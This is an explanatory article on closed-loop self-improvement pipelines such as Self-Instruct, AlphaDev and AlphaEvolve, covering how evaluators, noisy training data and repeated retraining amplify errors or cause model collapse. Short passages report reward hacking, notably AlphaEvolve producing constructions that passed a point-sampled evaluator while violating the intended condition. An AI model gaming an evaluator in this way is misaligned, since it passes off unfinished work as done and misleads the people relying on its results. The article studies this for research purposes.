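# Closed-loop self-improvement pipelines such as Self-Instruct and AlphaDev, and how they can amplify their own errors

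## What is a closed-loop self-improvement pipeline, and when does it amplify errors?

In a closed-loop self-improvement pipeline, an AI system generates candidate outputs, a test or judge selects among them, and the selected outputs are used to train or prompt the system that generates the next batch. Developers build such pipelines largely because examples written by people are slow and costly to collect. *Self-Instruct* (2023) describes an early pipeline in which the language model GPT-3 started from 175 tasks written by people and produced about 52,000 more instructions with answers. Training on these made GPT-3 far better at doing what users ask. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system trained to assemble short sorting routines from basic processor instructions. Several of its routines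 beat the best human versions.

A closed-loop system learns from or builds on its earlier output, so a flaw in one batch can return in the next. An artefact is a feature of the output that comes from the loop and not from the task, such as a wrong answer or a verbal tic. Amplification means that an artefact becomes more common or stronger from one round to the next. An artefact that persists at the same level is a milder problem.

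A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which the model learns to imitate. When the examples are instructions paired with answers, this is called instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Both methods need an evaluator to judge which outputs are good. The evaluator may be a suite of tests, a program that measures speed, a proof checker, another language model, or the model being trained.

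### The four stages, and what enters from outside

Each round begins with the generation stage, in which the model writes candidates, usually more than the pipeline will keep. In the selection stage, the evaluator accepts, rejects or scores them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys the filters in use, including a check of the final answer, a set of safety principles, a majority vote over many attempts at the same question, and the model's own evaluation. In the reuse stage, the accepted candidates become training examples or go into the prompts for later candidates. The next round uses the altered model or prompt.

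Few self-improvement pipelines are sealed off from outside information. The definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the loop run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on the one before, so a pipeline can still use separate verifiers, teacher models and reward models. Outside information can enter at every stage. Seed tasks, the human-written examples from which a loop starts, shape what the model generates. An evaluator that runs code adds information about what a program actually does, which the model may not have known. At the reuse stage, developers can mix real data (data the loop did not make) into the training set. People can also write the tests, pick the outputs they prefer, or inspect a sample between rounds.

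These routes matter because a model has no independent way to recognise a mistake it makes consistently. If it gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, a majority vote among its answers will confirm the mistake. Running a program provides an independent check, because the result doesn't depend on how often the model proposes that program.

### Retraining a model, evolving programs, and AlphaDev

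Pipelines also differ in how they use the accepted output. Some use it to update the model's weights. The model generates outputs, the evaluator selects among them, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning produces a new model that generates the next round. A flaw that the evaluator misses becomes part of the model and can then appear in unrelated tasks.

The original Self-Instruct is only partly a closed-loop pipeline. Its pool of tasks grew in rounds, with newly accepted instructions serving as examples in later prompts, but the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 only once, after the pool was complete, so the same unchanged model generated every new task. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about the effects of repeated retraining, although people often cite it as the standard example of a system that teaches itself.

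In the other family, the weights stay fixed and a population of programs evolves. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design as FunSearch. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AlphaEvolve, and applies it to 67 mathematical problems. The search starts from a few simple programs. A pretrained language model receives some of the better-scoring ones and writes altered versions, a fixed evaluator program runs and scores each version, and the model then alters the higher-scoring ones again. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the language model, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

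The programs are stored in a database of limited size. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that the database ranks them by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. A program therefore has to survive repeated comparison as well as its first test. Artefacts in this family accumulate in the stored programs, so a researcher who finds a fault in the evaluator can discard those programs, repair the scoring code and start again with the same language model. A developer who has retrained a model on faulty output would have to go back to older weights to start again.

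Some newer systems train the language model while the programs evolve. *PACEvolve++* (2026) discusses two of them, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which accepted records of an agent's work may help update the next version of the model.

AlphaDev doesn't fit neatly into either family. It uses a neural network, rather than a language model with knowledge of human code, to guide a search through a single-player game in which each move adds one instruction to a program. The network is then trained on these games, so AlphaDev does learn from its own output. But the score comes from running the program on test sequences and comparing the results with correctly sorted ones, with an added reward for speed. A game that ends in a broken program therefore enters the training data with a poor score. In fine-tuning on accepted answers, by contrast,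 a wrong answer that passes the filter becomes an example to imitate, just like the correct ones.

### Four kinds of artefact

The simplest kind of error is a wrong answer. *Self-Instruct* reports that one of its researchers checked 200 generated examples and found that only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable responses.

A pipeline can also lose variety while every output remains acceptable. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove that, in an idealised setting, a model retrained only on selected outputs converges to producing only the highest-scoring ones. Models trained for several rounds on the output of earlier models can lose both accuracy and variety even when nobody selects the outputs, a decline known as model collapse.

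Pipelines can also amplify habits and biases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but well-documented example. A reward meant to encourage a playful persona favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, so the model used those words more often, and some of the resulting text ended up in later fine-tuning data.

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Georgiev and colleagues encountered it in AlphaEvolve when an evaluator checked only separate points for a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive. The search found constructions that passed the test but violated the condition. An evaluator may accept other wrong answers by accident, but it accepts a successful hack nearly every time.

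### A small model of amplification

Simple arithmetic can separate the loops that amplify errors from those that remove them. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a share p of the items a model generates is wrong, and that the evaluator accepts a right item with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Among the accepted items, the share of wrong ones is then

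pb / (pb + (1 − p)a).

The formula is easier to follow in odds, the number of wrong items for each right one. Selection multiplies the odds of error by b/a. If the retrained model makes errors in the same proportion as its training data, the next round multiplies the new odds by b/a again.

If p starts at 40%, close to the share of faulty outputs in the Self-Instruct sample, an evaluator with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 divides the odds of an error by three in every round, and the share of errors falls to 18%, then 7%, then 2%. An evaluator with a = 0.8 and b = 0.9 accepts wrong items slightly more often than right ones, as might happen if it favours confident answers and the wrong ones sound more confident. The odds then grow by an eighth per round. The first round raises the share of errors only from 40% to 43%, which a small spot check would miss, but after ten rounds it reaches about 68% and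 is still rising.

Only the ratio of a to b determines how the evaluator changes the share of errors. An evaluator that rejects half of all items at random leaves that share unchanged, and the pipeline must generate twice as many items to get the same amount of data. An evaluator that accepts 20% of right items and 2% of wrong ones reduces the share of errors faster than the one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, even though it rejects most of the right items.

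Researchers have measured a and b for some evaluators. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of evaluator errors. In one, a rule-based checker of mathematical answers rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so a is about 0.90 and b is zero. A language model judging answers to the same set of problems rejected 16.2% of the right ones and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, so a is about 0.84 and b about 0.34. By the arithmetic above, the rule-based checker would eliminate errors in a single round, and the language model would reduce the odds of an error by a factor of about 2.5 each round.

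Real data change the outcome. If a share m of each round's training set is clean data from outside, the share of errors after the round becomes

(1 − m)pb / (pb + (1 − p)a).

When errors are rare, this multiplies their share by about (1 − m)b/a. If that number is below 1, errors die out. Otherwise their share levels off, at ((1 − m)b − a)/(b − a) when b is larger than a. The table shows how the share of errors changes when it starts at 40%.

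| a | b | Real data (m) | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | none | 18% | 7% | 2% | below 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | none | 43% | 46% | 49% | 68% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 41% | 41% | 42% | 46% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 30% | 23% | 17% | 3% | 0% |

For the evaluator with a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the dividing line is a real-data share of about 11%. A worse evaluator takes more real data to offset. If it passed wrong items three times as often as right ones, real data would have to make up more than two thirds of every training set.

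### How the model compares with published results

The formula without real data is a special case of a more general one. Ferbach and colleagues study a model that generates several items at a time, from which a user picks one with a probability that depends on a reward r. When the user chooses among very many items, each round multiplies each item's frequency by e^r and then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. Replacing e^r with a for right items and b for wrong ones gives the special case. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that when every round includes real data, the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference data while its average reward still rises above the starting level. Real data limit the drift but do not eliminate it, as with the 5% share in the table.

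Reinforcement learning follows a different equation with the same boundary. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a common method that compares each answer with others to the same question. In their theory, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if a is larger than b, stays constant if the two are equal, and grows until wrong answers dominate if a is smaller. They then trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on separate validation problems rose or fell according to the same rule.

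Selection also multiplies right answers, if the model produces some. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a loop used an exact interpreter for a small programming language as its evaluator, and the trained model found correct programs more often with each round. But given enough attempts per problem, the base model overtook the trained one in every run. The loop had made rare solutions common without adding new ones. Rad and colleagues reach the same limit in theory, showing that selection can't multiply right answers to a question if the model never produces one.

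### Where the assumptions fail

The illustration assumes that the model's output contains the same share of errors as its training data, that real data contain no errors, and that a and b stay fixed.

A learner may do better than reproduce the errors in its training data, because scattered mistakes can cancel out. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) analyses one round of training a two-way classifier on unlimited generated labels. The classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below 1/(1 + b/a), the point where half the labels the evaluator accepts are wrong. Above that rate, it learns the labels exactly the wrong way round. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the threshold is about 47%, so a 40% starting error rate would lead to perfect accuracy after one round, where the illustration predicts 43% errors. Open-ended text has no such simple majority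 to cancel out mistakes, and a model may also introduce new errors in each round, which the arithmetic leaves out.

The assumption that real data are free of errors is also an idealisation. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and wrong labels for about 20% of PRM800K, a set of human judgements on steps in mathematical reasoning. If a tenth of the real data in the table's last row were wrong, errors would level off at about 13% instead of disappearing.

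The assumption of fixed a and b is the weakest of the three. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an evaluator working without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator and 83% from a stronger one. Human selectors can change too, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes change along with the output they see. Even if the evaluator never changes, b is an average over many kinds of wrong answer, and selection favours the kind that passes most often. Suppose the evaluator with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 always accepts one kind of wrong answer, and the model starts with one of these for every thousand right answers. The total share of errors falls steeply at first, as in the table. But the ratio of these wrong answers to right answers grows by a ninth each round, and after 66 rounds the two are equally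 common.

Random mistakes in the reward can do much less harm than mistakes the model can learn to exploit. One model that Gupta and Joshi discuss scored 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. A different experiment, on arithmetic tasks, deliberately rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", an error the model could learn to trigger. Its first-attempt accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct evaluator.

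## How does Self-Instruct work, and how did it succeed with so many wrong answers?

GPT-3 learned to follow instructions from a training set in which about two in five answers were wrong. It had already learned a great deal before that training but rarely gave an answer and then stopped, and even flawed examples could teach it to do that. Later research mostly supports this explanation for a single round of training, but gives much less reason to expect the same result when a model retrains on its own mistakes several times.

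### How the pool of tasks grows

The researchers and their labmates wrote the 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. To get new tasks, their program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had written. It listed them as Tasks 1 to 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and left Task 9 blank for GPT-3 to fill in. *Self-Instruct* presents the two generated instructions as a way to add variety. The six human-written ones kept most of every prompt free of GPT-3's writing, however large the pool became.

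GPT-3 then wrote examples for each new instruction. It first used a second prompt, which included 31 labelled cases, to judge whether the instruction described a classification task, meaning one with a short list of possible answers. For all other tasks, it invented an input, such as a clumsy sentence to rephrase, and then wrote the output.

On classification tasks, generating the input before the label produced lopsided data. When GPT-3 wrote sentences for a grammar checker, it usually wrote grammatical ones, so the examples would have taught a model to approve nearly everything. For these tasks, the researchers instead had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each one. That evened out the labels, although an input could still fail to match its label.

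### What the filters check

A new instruction enters the pool only if its wording differs enough from every instruction already there. The measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score in its usual form is

2L / (m + n).

Self-Instruct scored each new instruction for word overlap with existing ones, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for identical text, and rejected any that reached 0.7. One of the seed tasks reads "Sort the given list ascendingly." The filter would reject "Sort the given list alphabetically," a different task, because it shares four of its five words with the seed and scores 0.8. "Put these numbers in order from smallest to largest" is much the same task as the seed but would pass because it shares no words with it.

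The other filters are simple rules that remove very long or very short instructions and those containing words such as "image" or "graph", which a text-only model usually can't handle. They also remove duplicate examples, outputs that only repeat the input, and examples that pair the same input with different outputs.

None of these rules tests whether an answer is true. The rule against conflicting outputs comes closest, but a wrong answer passes it if GPT-3 answered only once or gave the same answer every time. The filters probably accept right and wrong answers at similar rates, so the share of errors would stay about the same.

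The paper's appendix lists several flawed examples that got through. In one, the instruction is to find who has the highest salary among people in line for an interview, whose answers are recorded as numbers. The input lists six people with five numbers each, ranging from 2 to 31, but none is labeled as a salary, so the question has no answer. The output is "Highest salary". No rule catches the example because its wording is new, it contains no forbidden word, and the output doesn't copy the input. A model can't learn anything about salaries from it, but does get one more demonstration of following an instruction with a short phrase on the topic and then ending the text.

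### The quality review and the scores

The finished data set held 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples and cost about $600 to generate. One person reviewed 200 examples and found that the instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, the input suited the task in 79%, and the output was correct in 58%. Only 54% were right in every field.

Fine-tuning on this material raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark whose test set has 119 language tasks with 100 items each. InstructGPT-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8. Training GPT-3 on an existing collection of human-written prompts gave 37.9. Using the benchmark's own training tasks gave 49.5, and adding the generated data raised that to 51.6.

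Both the review and the benchmark have limits. With a sample of 200, sampling error alone means the true share of correct outputs could be anywhere from about 51% to 65%. The result also depends on the reviewer's standard, and a second reviewer might have counted more errors. For example, the appendix marks as fully valid an explanation of how to tie shoelaces that tells the reader to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the end. In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024) had several experts label errors in instruction data and found that even experts missed crucial details until they discussed the cases together.

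The benchmark also uses ROUGE-L, here to compare the model's answer with a reference answer, and multiplies the score by 100. A score of 6.8 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-3 was right 7% of the time. Suppose the reference answer is "positive" and a model writes "positive" followed by 60 words of rambling. That answer scores about 3 out of 100, but would have scored 100 if the model had stopped after the first word. Untrained GPT-3 often rambled this way, so part of the 33-point gain may come only from learning to stop.

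Human ratings suggest the gain was still real. Two of the researchers rated responses to 252 new instructions without knowing which model had written each response. The trained GPT-3's share of acceptable responses, including those with minor flaws, was within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT-001's.

### Does noisy data teach format more than fact?

The researchers suggested that flawed examples still helped because most had the right format or were partly correct. Consistent with this, performance on Super-NaturalInstructions stopped improving after a few hundred generated instructions, which is too few to teach much knowledge but enough to show what an answer looks like. Human ratings improved for longer, levelling off at around 16,000 instructions.

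Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested the idea on the same benchmark with a much smaller model. On classification tasks, training on one example per task raised the share of the model's answers in an allowed form from 27% to 97%. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% scored by guessing at random among the allowed answers. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so more data taught the model more than format.

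In another experiment, Kung and Peng put wrong worked examples into the training prompts, and scores hardly changed as long as each task had no more than 50 training items. This result may not apply to Self-Instruct, because the answers the model was trained to produce in their experiment were still correct, while those in Self-Instruct were often wrong.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) tested this more closely by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 written solutions to mathematics problems. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 56.7% across four mathematics benchmarks. Training on solutions that all reached the right answer raised the average to 66.3%. Training on solutions that all reached a wrong answer raised it to 63.1%, two thirds of the gain from correct ones. Shuffling the steps of correct solutions eliminated the gain.

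The same researchers also replaced digits in the correct solutions with random ones. Accuracy was still 62% with 70% of the digits replaced, but fell to 2.7% with all of them replaced. The drop was probably so sudden because the right digit is still by far the most common when 70% are replaced. It appears about 37% of the time, since 30% of the digits are unchanged and another 7% match by chance, while each wrong digit appears about 7% of the time. When all the digits are replaced, the right digit is no more common than any other.

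Scattered errors can therefore cancel out, and Self-Instruct's errors were probably quite scattered. The data set had fewer than two examples per instruction, so the same wrong answer seldom had a chance to recur. Noise in the instructions may matter even less. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that deliberately garbling training instructions can improve a model's results on clean instructions, although the effect varies between models.

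Errors in training data can have little effect on a model's overall score, but a model can still learn an error that is repeated consistently. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether about 8% of their training examples contained errors, and the models scored 35.7 and 35.9 on held-out tasks. But they also tested an existing model, T0, on a prompt template that, because of a fault, had always appeared with an empty answer in its training data. T0 returned an empty answer every time.

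Even scattered errors make the trained model somewhat worse. The Self-Instruct researchers had OpenAI's best general-purpose model at the time rewrite all the outputs, and GPT-3 trained on the improved set did 10% better in human ratings.

### What one round of training leaves open

The largest benefit of the noisy data was that it taught GPT-3 the format of an answer, which the model could learn only once. A second round would have started from a model that already answered instructions and then stopped, so the data would no longer have provided that benefit but would still have contained wrong answers.

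In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned a more capable model, GPT-4o, which already followed instructions well. They used sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers in each set correct. Performance recovered reliably only when at least half the answers were correct, and even at 90%, most of the fine-tuned models did worse than the original GPT-4o.

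The exact effect of small amounts of error is unclear, because the paper's abstract calls the damage from 10–25% wrong answers dramatic, while its results section calls it insignificant. Two of the paper's three authors also work for Invisible Technologies, a company that supplies AI training data. The broader contrast with GPT-3 is still informative, because a model that has already learned the format has little to gain from bad examples and may get worse.

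Self-Instruct also didn't measure how many errors the fine-tuned GPT-3 would make when writing a new batch of tasks. The error rate might have fallen from 42%, because the trained model stays on topic, or risen, because it had learned from wrong answers. The researchers worried that repeating the process could amplify social biases.

### Alpaca and its cleaned versions

Errors can also spread without a loop, when one model's output trains another. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks but used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write 52,000 examples. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model, for less than $600 in total. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times.

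Alpaca also made things up, apparently more often than the model that generated its training data. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the city lost that status in 1974. The project's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists several simplifications of the original Self-Instruct method. One was to treat classification tasks like any others, which removed the step that had kept their labels balanced.

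Volunteers soon began to correct the data by hand and with simple rules, in a project called AlpacaDataCleaned. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 Alpaca examples that no longer appeared in the cleaned version, paired each with a similar example from that version, and had three experts compare them. They kept only errors on which all three agreed, 146 in total:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
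|---|---|---|
| Noise | 77 | The input field contains "No input required." |
| Needs images, tables or web access | 29 | A summary of an article that the model could not open |
| Wrong fact or arithmetic | 14 | The average of 10, 12 and 15 given as 12.67 |
| Other faults in the output | 13 | An empty answer |
| Missing or unclear information | 13 | A request to summarise an article that isn't there |

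More than half of the errors were leftovers from the generation process, such as a stray "No input required", and fewer than a tenth were false facts or bad arithmetic. These proportions may not hold for Alpaca as a whole, because the sample came from examples that volunteers had already changed or removed. People skimming thousands of entries notice such leftovers more easily than plausible false claims.

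Correcting the answers in a training set may not be enough if the student model lacks the knowledge behind them. The Decoder reports an argument by the OpenAI researcher John Schulman, using the example of a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Training on the right answer teaches a model that already knows the film to give that answer, but it may teach a model that doesn't know the film to answer questions whether or not it knows the answer. If Schulman is right, even a perfectly accurate data set could teach a small model to make things up, and checking the data for accuracy would not reveal the problem. Self-Instruct avoided much of this mismatch because GPT-3 was both teacher and student.

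Automatic cleaning can help considerably. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca example from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. When GPT-4 judged the results, a model trained on these examples beat one trained on all 52,002. It also beat a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, so the gain didn't come merely from using less data. ChatGPT and GPT-4 might share the same biases, but three people who compared the models on 160 prompts also favored the filtered one. They preferred it 63 times and the model trained on all the examples 33 times, with 64 ties.

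Filtering improved the style and usefulness of the answers, but the filtered models did worse on MMLU, a broad test of factual and academic knowledge. The smaller one scored 38.8%, against 40.9% for the model trained on the full, noisier set, and the larger one lost a similar amount.

### Finding errors automatically

Reading 52,000 examples by hand is slow, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for signs of error that appear during training. Their best method records the probability the model assigns to each token of the supplied answer, then averages this over the whole answer and all passes through the data. It ranks the examples from least to most probable, because an answer that stays improbable after repeated training is more likely to be wrong.

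They scored the ranking by average precision, which is higher when the true errors are near the top. On errors they had planted, the method scored 84%, compared with 50% for a random order. On the natural errors in Alpaca, it scored only 55%, compared with 45% for a random order. It was clearly useful for finding wrong facts and arithmetic, where it scored 56% and a random order scored 30%, but it was hardly better than chance for noise. A likely reason is that a stray phrase that recurs throughout the data soon becomes easy for the model to predict.

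The models in this experiment examined text written by another model. The weakness would be worse in a closed loop, where a model examines its own output, because a model tends to assign high probability to mistakes it makes consistently.

A model's internal activity may also signal errors in its training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern associated with a "toxic persona" that becomes more active as the share of incorrect code or health answers in the training data rises. The change is detectable when only 5% of the data are wrong. Developers could use it to identify data sets that need inspection, and they shouldn't assume that a few errors have no effect just because test scores hold steady.

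### What current pipelines do differently

Newer pipelines put much more effort into selecting training examples than Self-Instruct did. Yang and colleagues survey methods in which a model judges which examples are good and useful enough to learn from. Many pipelines also train a smaller model on long solutions written by a strong reasoning model.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of controlled tests, with more than 1,000 experiments on data for mathematics, code and science. For each design choice, the researchers generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model. Taking questions from the one or two best sources worked better than mixing many, and collecting up to 16 answers per question let them build a much larger data set. The model with the highest test scores was not the best teacher for generating those answers.

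They also tried many ways to remove bad answers, including verification by a language model and agreement among several answers. None gave a significant improvement. This seems to conflict with the AlpaGasus result, but the two studies filtered very different material. Many of Alpaca's faulty examples contained placeholders or impossible requests, while a strong reasoning model's wrong answer may come at the end of a long and mostly sound solution. The experiment with wrong mathematical solutions showed that a student can still learn from such a solution. The finding applies only to a single transfer from teacher to student, since the student never wrote training data for a later round.

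Developers have a stronger reason to be strict in reinforcement learning, because the stored answer determines which outputs earn a reward. *Vero* (2026), an open recipe for training models to reason about images, removes any question whose answer its scoring programs can't check reliably. It excludes open-ended descriptions, questions on which human annotators contradicted each other, and answers of the wrong type, such as a word where the question calls for a number. This filtering makes the reward more consistent, but a wrong answer can still pass if it is in a checkable form.

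## Does retraining on generated data degrade a model, and does real data prevent it?

Retraining on generated data degrades a model when each round's output replaces the earlier data. Keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it stops the error from growing without limit, at least in small language models and simple mathematical settings, but the generated batches may still not improve the model. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to a repeated Self-Instruct loop. Human data plus five rounds of generated tasks gave slightly lower scores than the human data alone.

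### How rare cases disappear

A generated data set is a finite sample of what a model can produce, so it can miss rare things. Suppose a word occurs once in a corpus of a million words, and a model learns every word's frequency exactly. If the model then writes a million words, there is a 37% chance that the rare word won't be among them. If it is missing, a second model trained only on that text gives the word a probability of zero, and no later round can bring it back.

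Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast a model loses words when it is repeatedly retrained on generated data. The time to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. By their formula, a word that occurred once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds of retraining, and a word that occurred ten times has about an 82% chance.

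Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two sources of error besides sampling. First, a model may be too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps puts probability in the gap between them, where no real data lie. Second, training may miss the best fit the model could achieve. The next model is trained on samples from the flawed one, so it inherits both the missing cases and the false ones, then adds errors of its own. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

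### A worked example with a bell curve

A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a mean and a variance, which measures its spread. Suppose that each round draws n numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and throws the numbers away. Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. The variance of that curve is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Since the sample's mean always sits closer to the sample than the true mean does, this estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds,

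expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. With n = 10,000, about 99% remains.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, a standard correction, removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in practically every run, because the random changes multiply. If a quantity is equally likely to grow by half or shrink by half, it stays level on average, but one step of each kind leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of it. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant while the variance in a typical run shrinks. For n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the corrected estimate, and only about 13% with the uncorrected maximum likelihood estimate.

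The mean also drifts, because each round centres its curve on a slightly different sample. After 100 rounds of maximum-likelihood fitting with n = 100, it has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the drifting mean causes this growth, not the vanishing variance. They found eight different definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, and several disputes in the field arise because papers use different ones.

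### The 2024 experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, using wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They first fine-tuned the model on the real text, cut into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then read each block and predicted the next 64 tokens, which produced a generated data set as large as the original. The next model trained on that set and generated another, and so on.

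They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later rounds kept no real data, the models got worse but still predicted the text much better than the model did before any fine-tuning. The paper puts the loss at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. The first reading, which is the smaller rise, fits better with Schaeffer and colleagues' account of an earlier version of the paper, in which perplexity levelled off at 12.5–50% above that of the first model.

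The decline is easier to see in the samples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled.

When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. But those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data.

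The test was severe because each round largely replaced the earlier data and the models generated text by beam search. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it discards unusual phrasing faster than random sampling would. But the models always continued blocks of real text, so the prompts brought some outside information into every round.

### What changes when data accumulate

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replace old data. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In every round, the current model generated a new collection of the same size. In one series, each new model trained only on the newest collection, and error on test stories rose from round to round. In another,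 each new model trained on the original stories plus all the generated collections so far, and error stayed level or fell.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also generated, but outside the loop. The models trained on accumulated data also saw more text. To check whether that explained their advantage, the researchers enlarged the purely generated sets to the same size. Error still rose, though more slowly, so both the original stories and the amount of text mattered.

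Accumulation worked less well for images. In a series of models that generated faces, error still rose slowly, and the faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, shows why accumulation helps. The simplest version is estimating a single number w from noisy measurements. The average of the real measurements is w + e₁, where e₁ is a random error. The model then generates a batch of measurements centred on that estimate, with fresh noise, and their average is w + e₁ + e₂. Pooling the two equal batches gives

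w + e₁ + e₂/2.

The next batch centres on this new estimate. It makes up a third of the pool, so its noise counts for a third, and the estimate becomes

w + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3.

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add. After t rounds, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t² times the expected squared error after training on the real data alone. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same result for regression with d inputs and T examples per batch. In that setting, the first model's expected squared error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance.

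If each batch replaces the previous one, each round adds its full noise to the estimate, which becomes w + e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The squared error then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The table includes the intermediate case, in which the generated set grows every round but the real data are dropped.

| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing generated set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
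| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| In the long run | no limit | no limit | 1.645 |

The bound depends on keeping the early batches, which are still close to the real data, rather than on preserving a fixed share of real data, which make up only 1% of the accumulated set by round 100. But the error never falls below its starting level, because every generated batch contains e₁ and averaging can't remove a shared error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes this criticism, arguing that accumulation avoids collapse but can still produce a worse model than the real data alone would.

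Training on accumulated data also takes more compute each round. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) kept all the data but trained each model on a subset of fixed size. Performance then declined slowly instead of collapsing.

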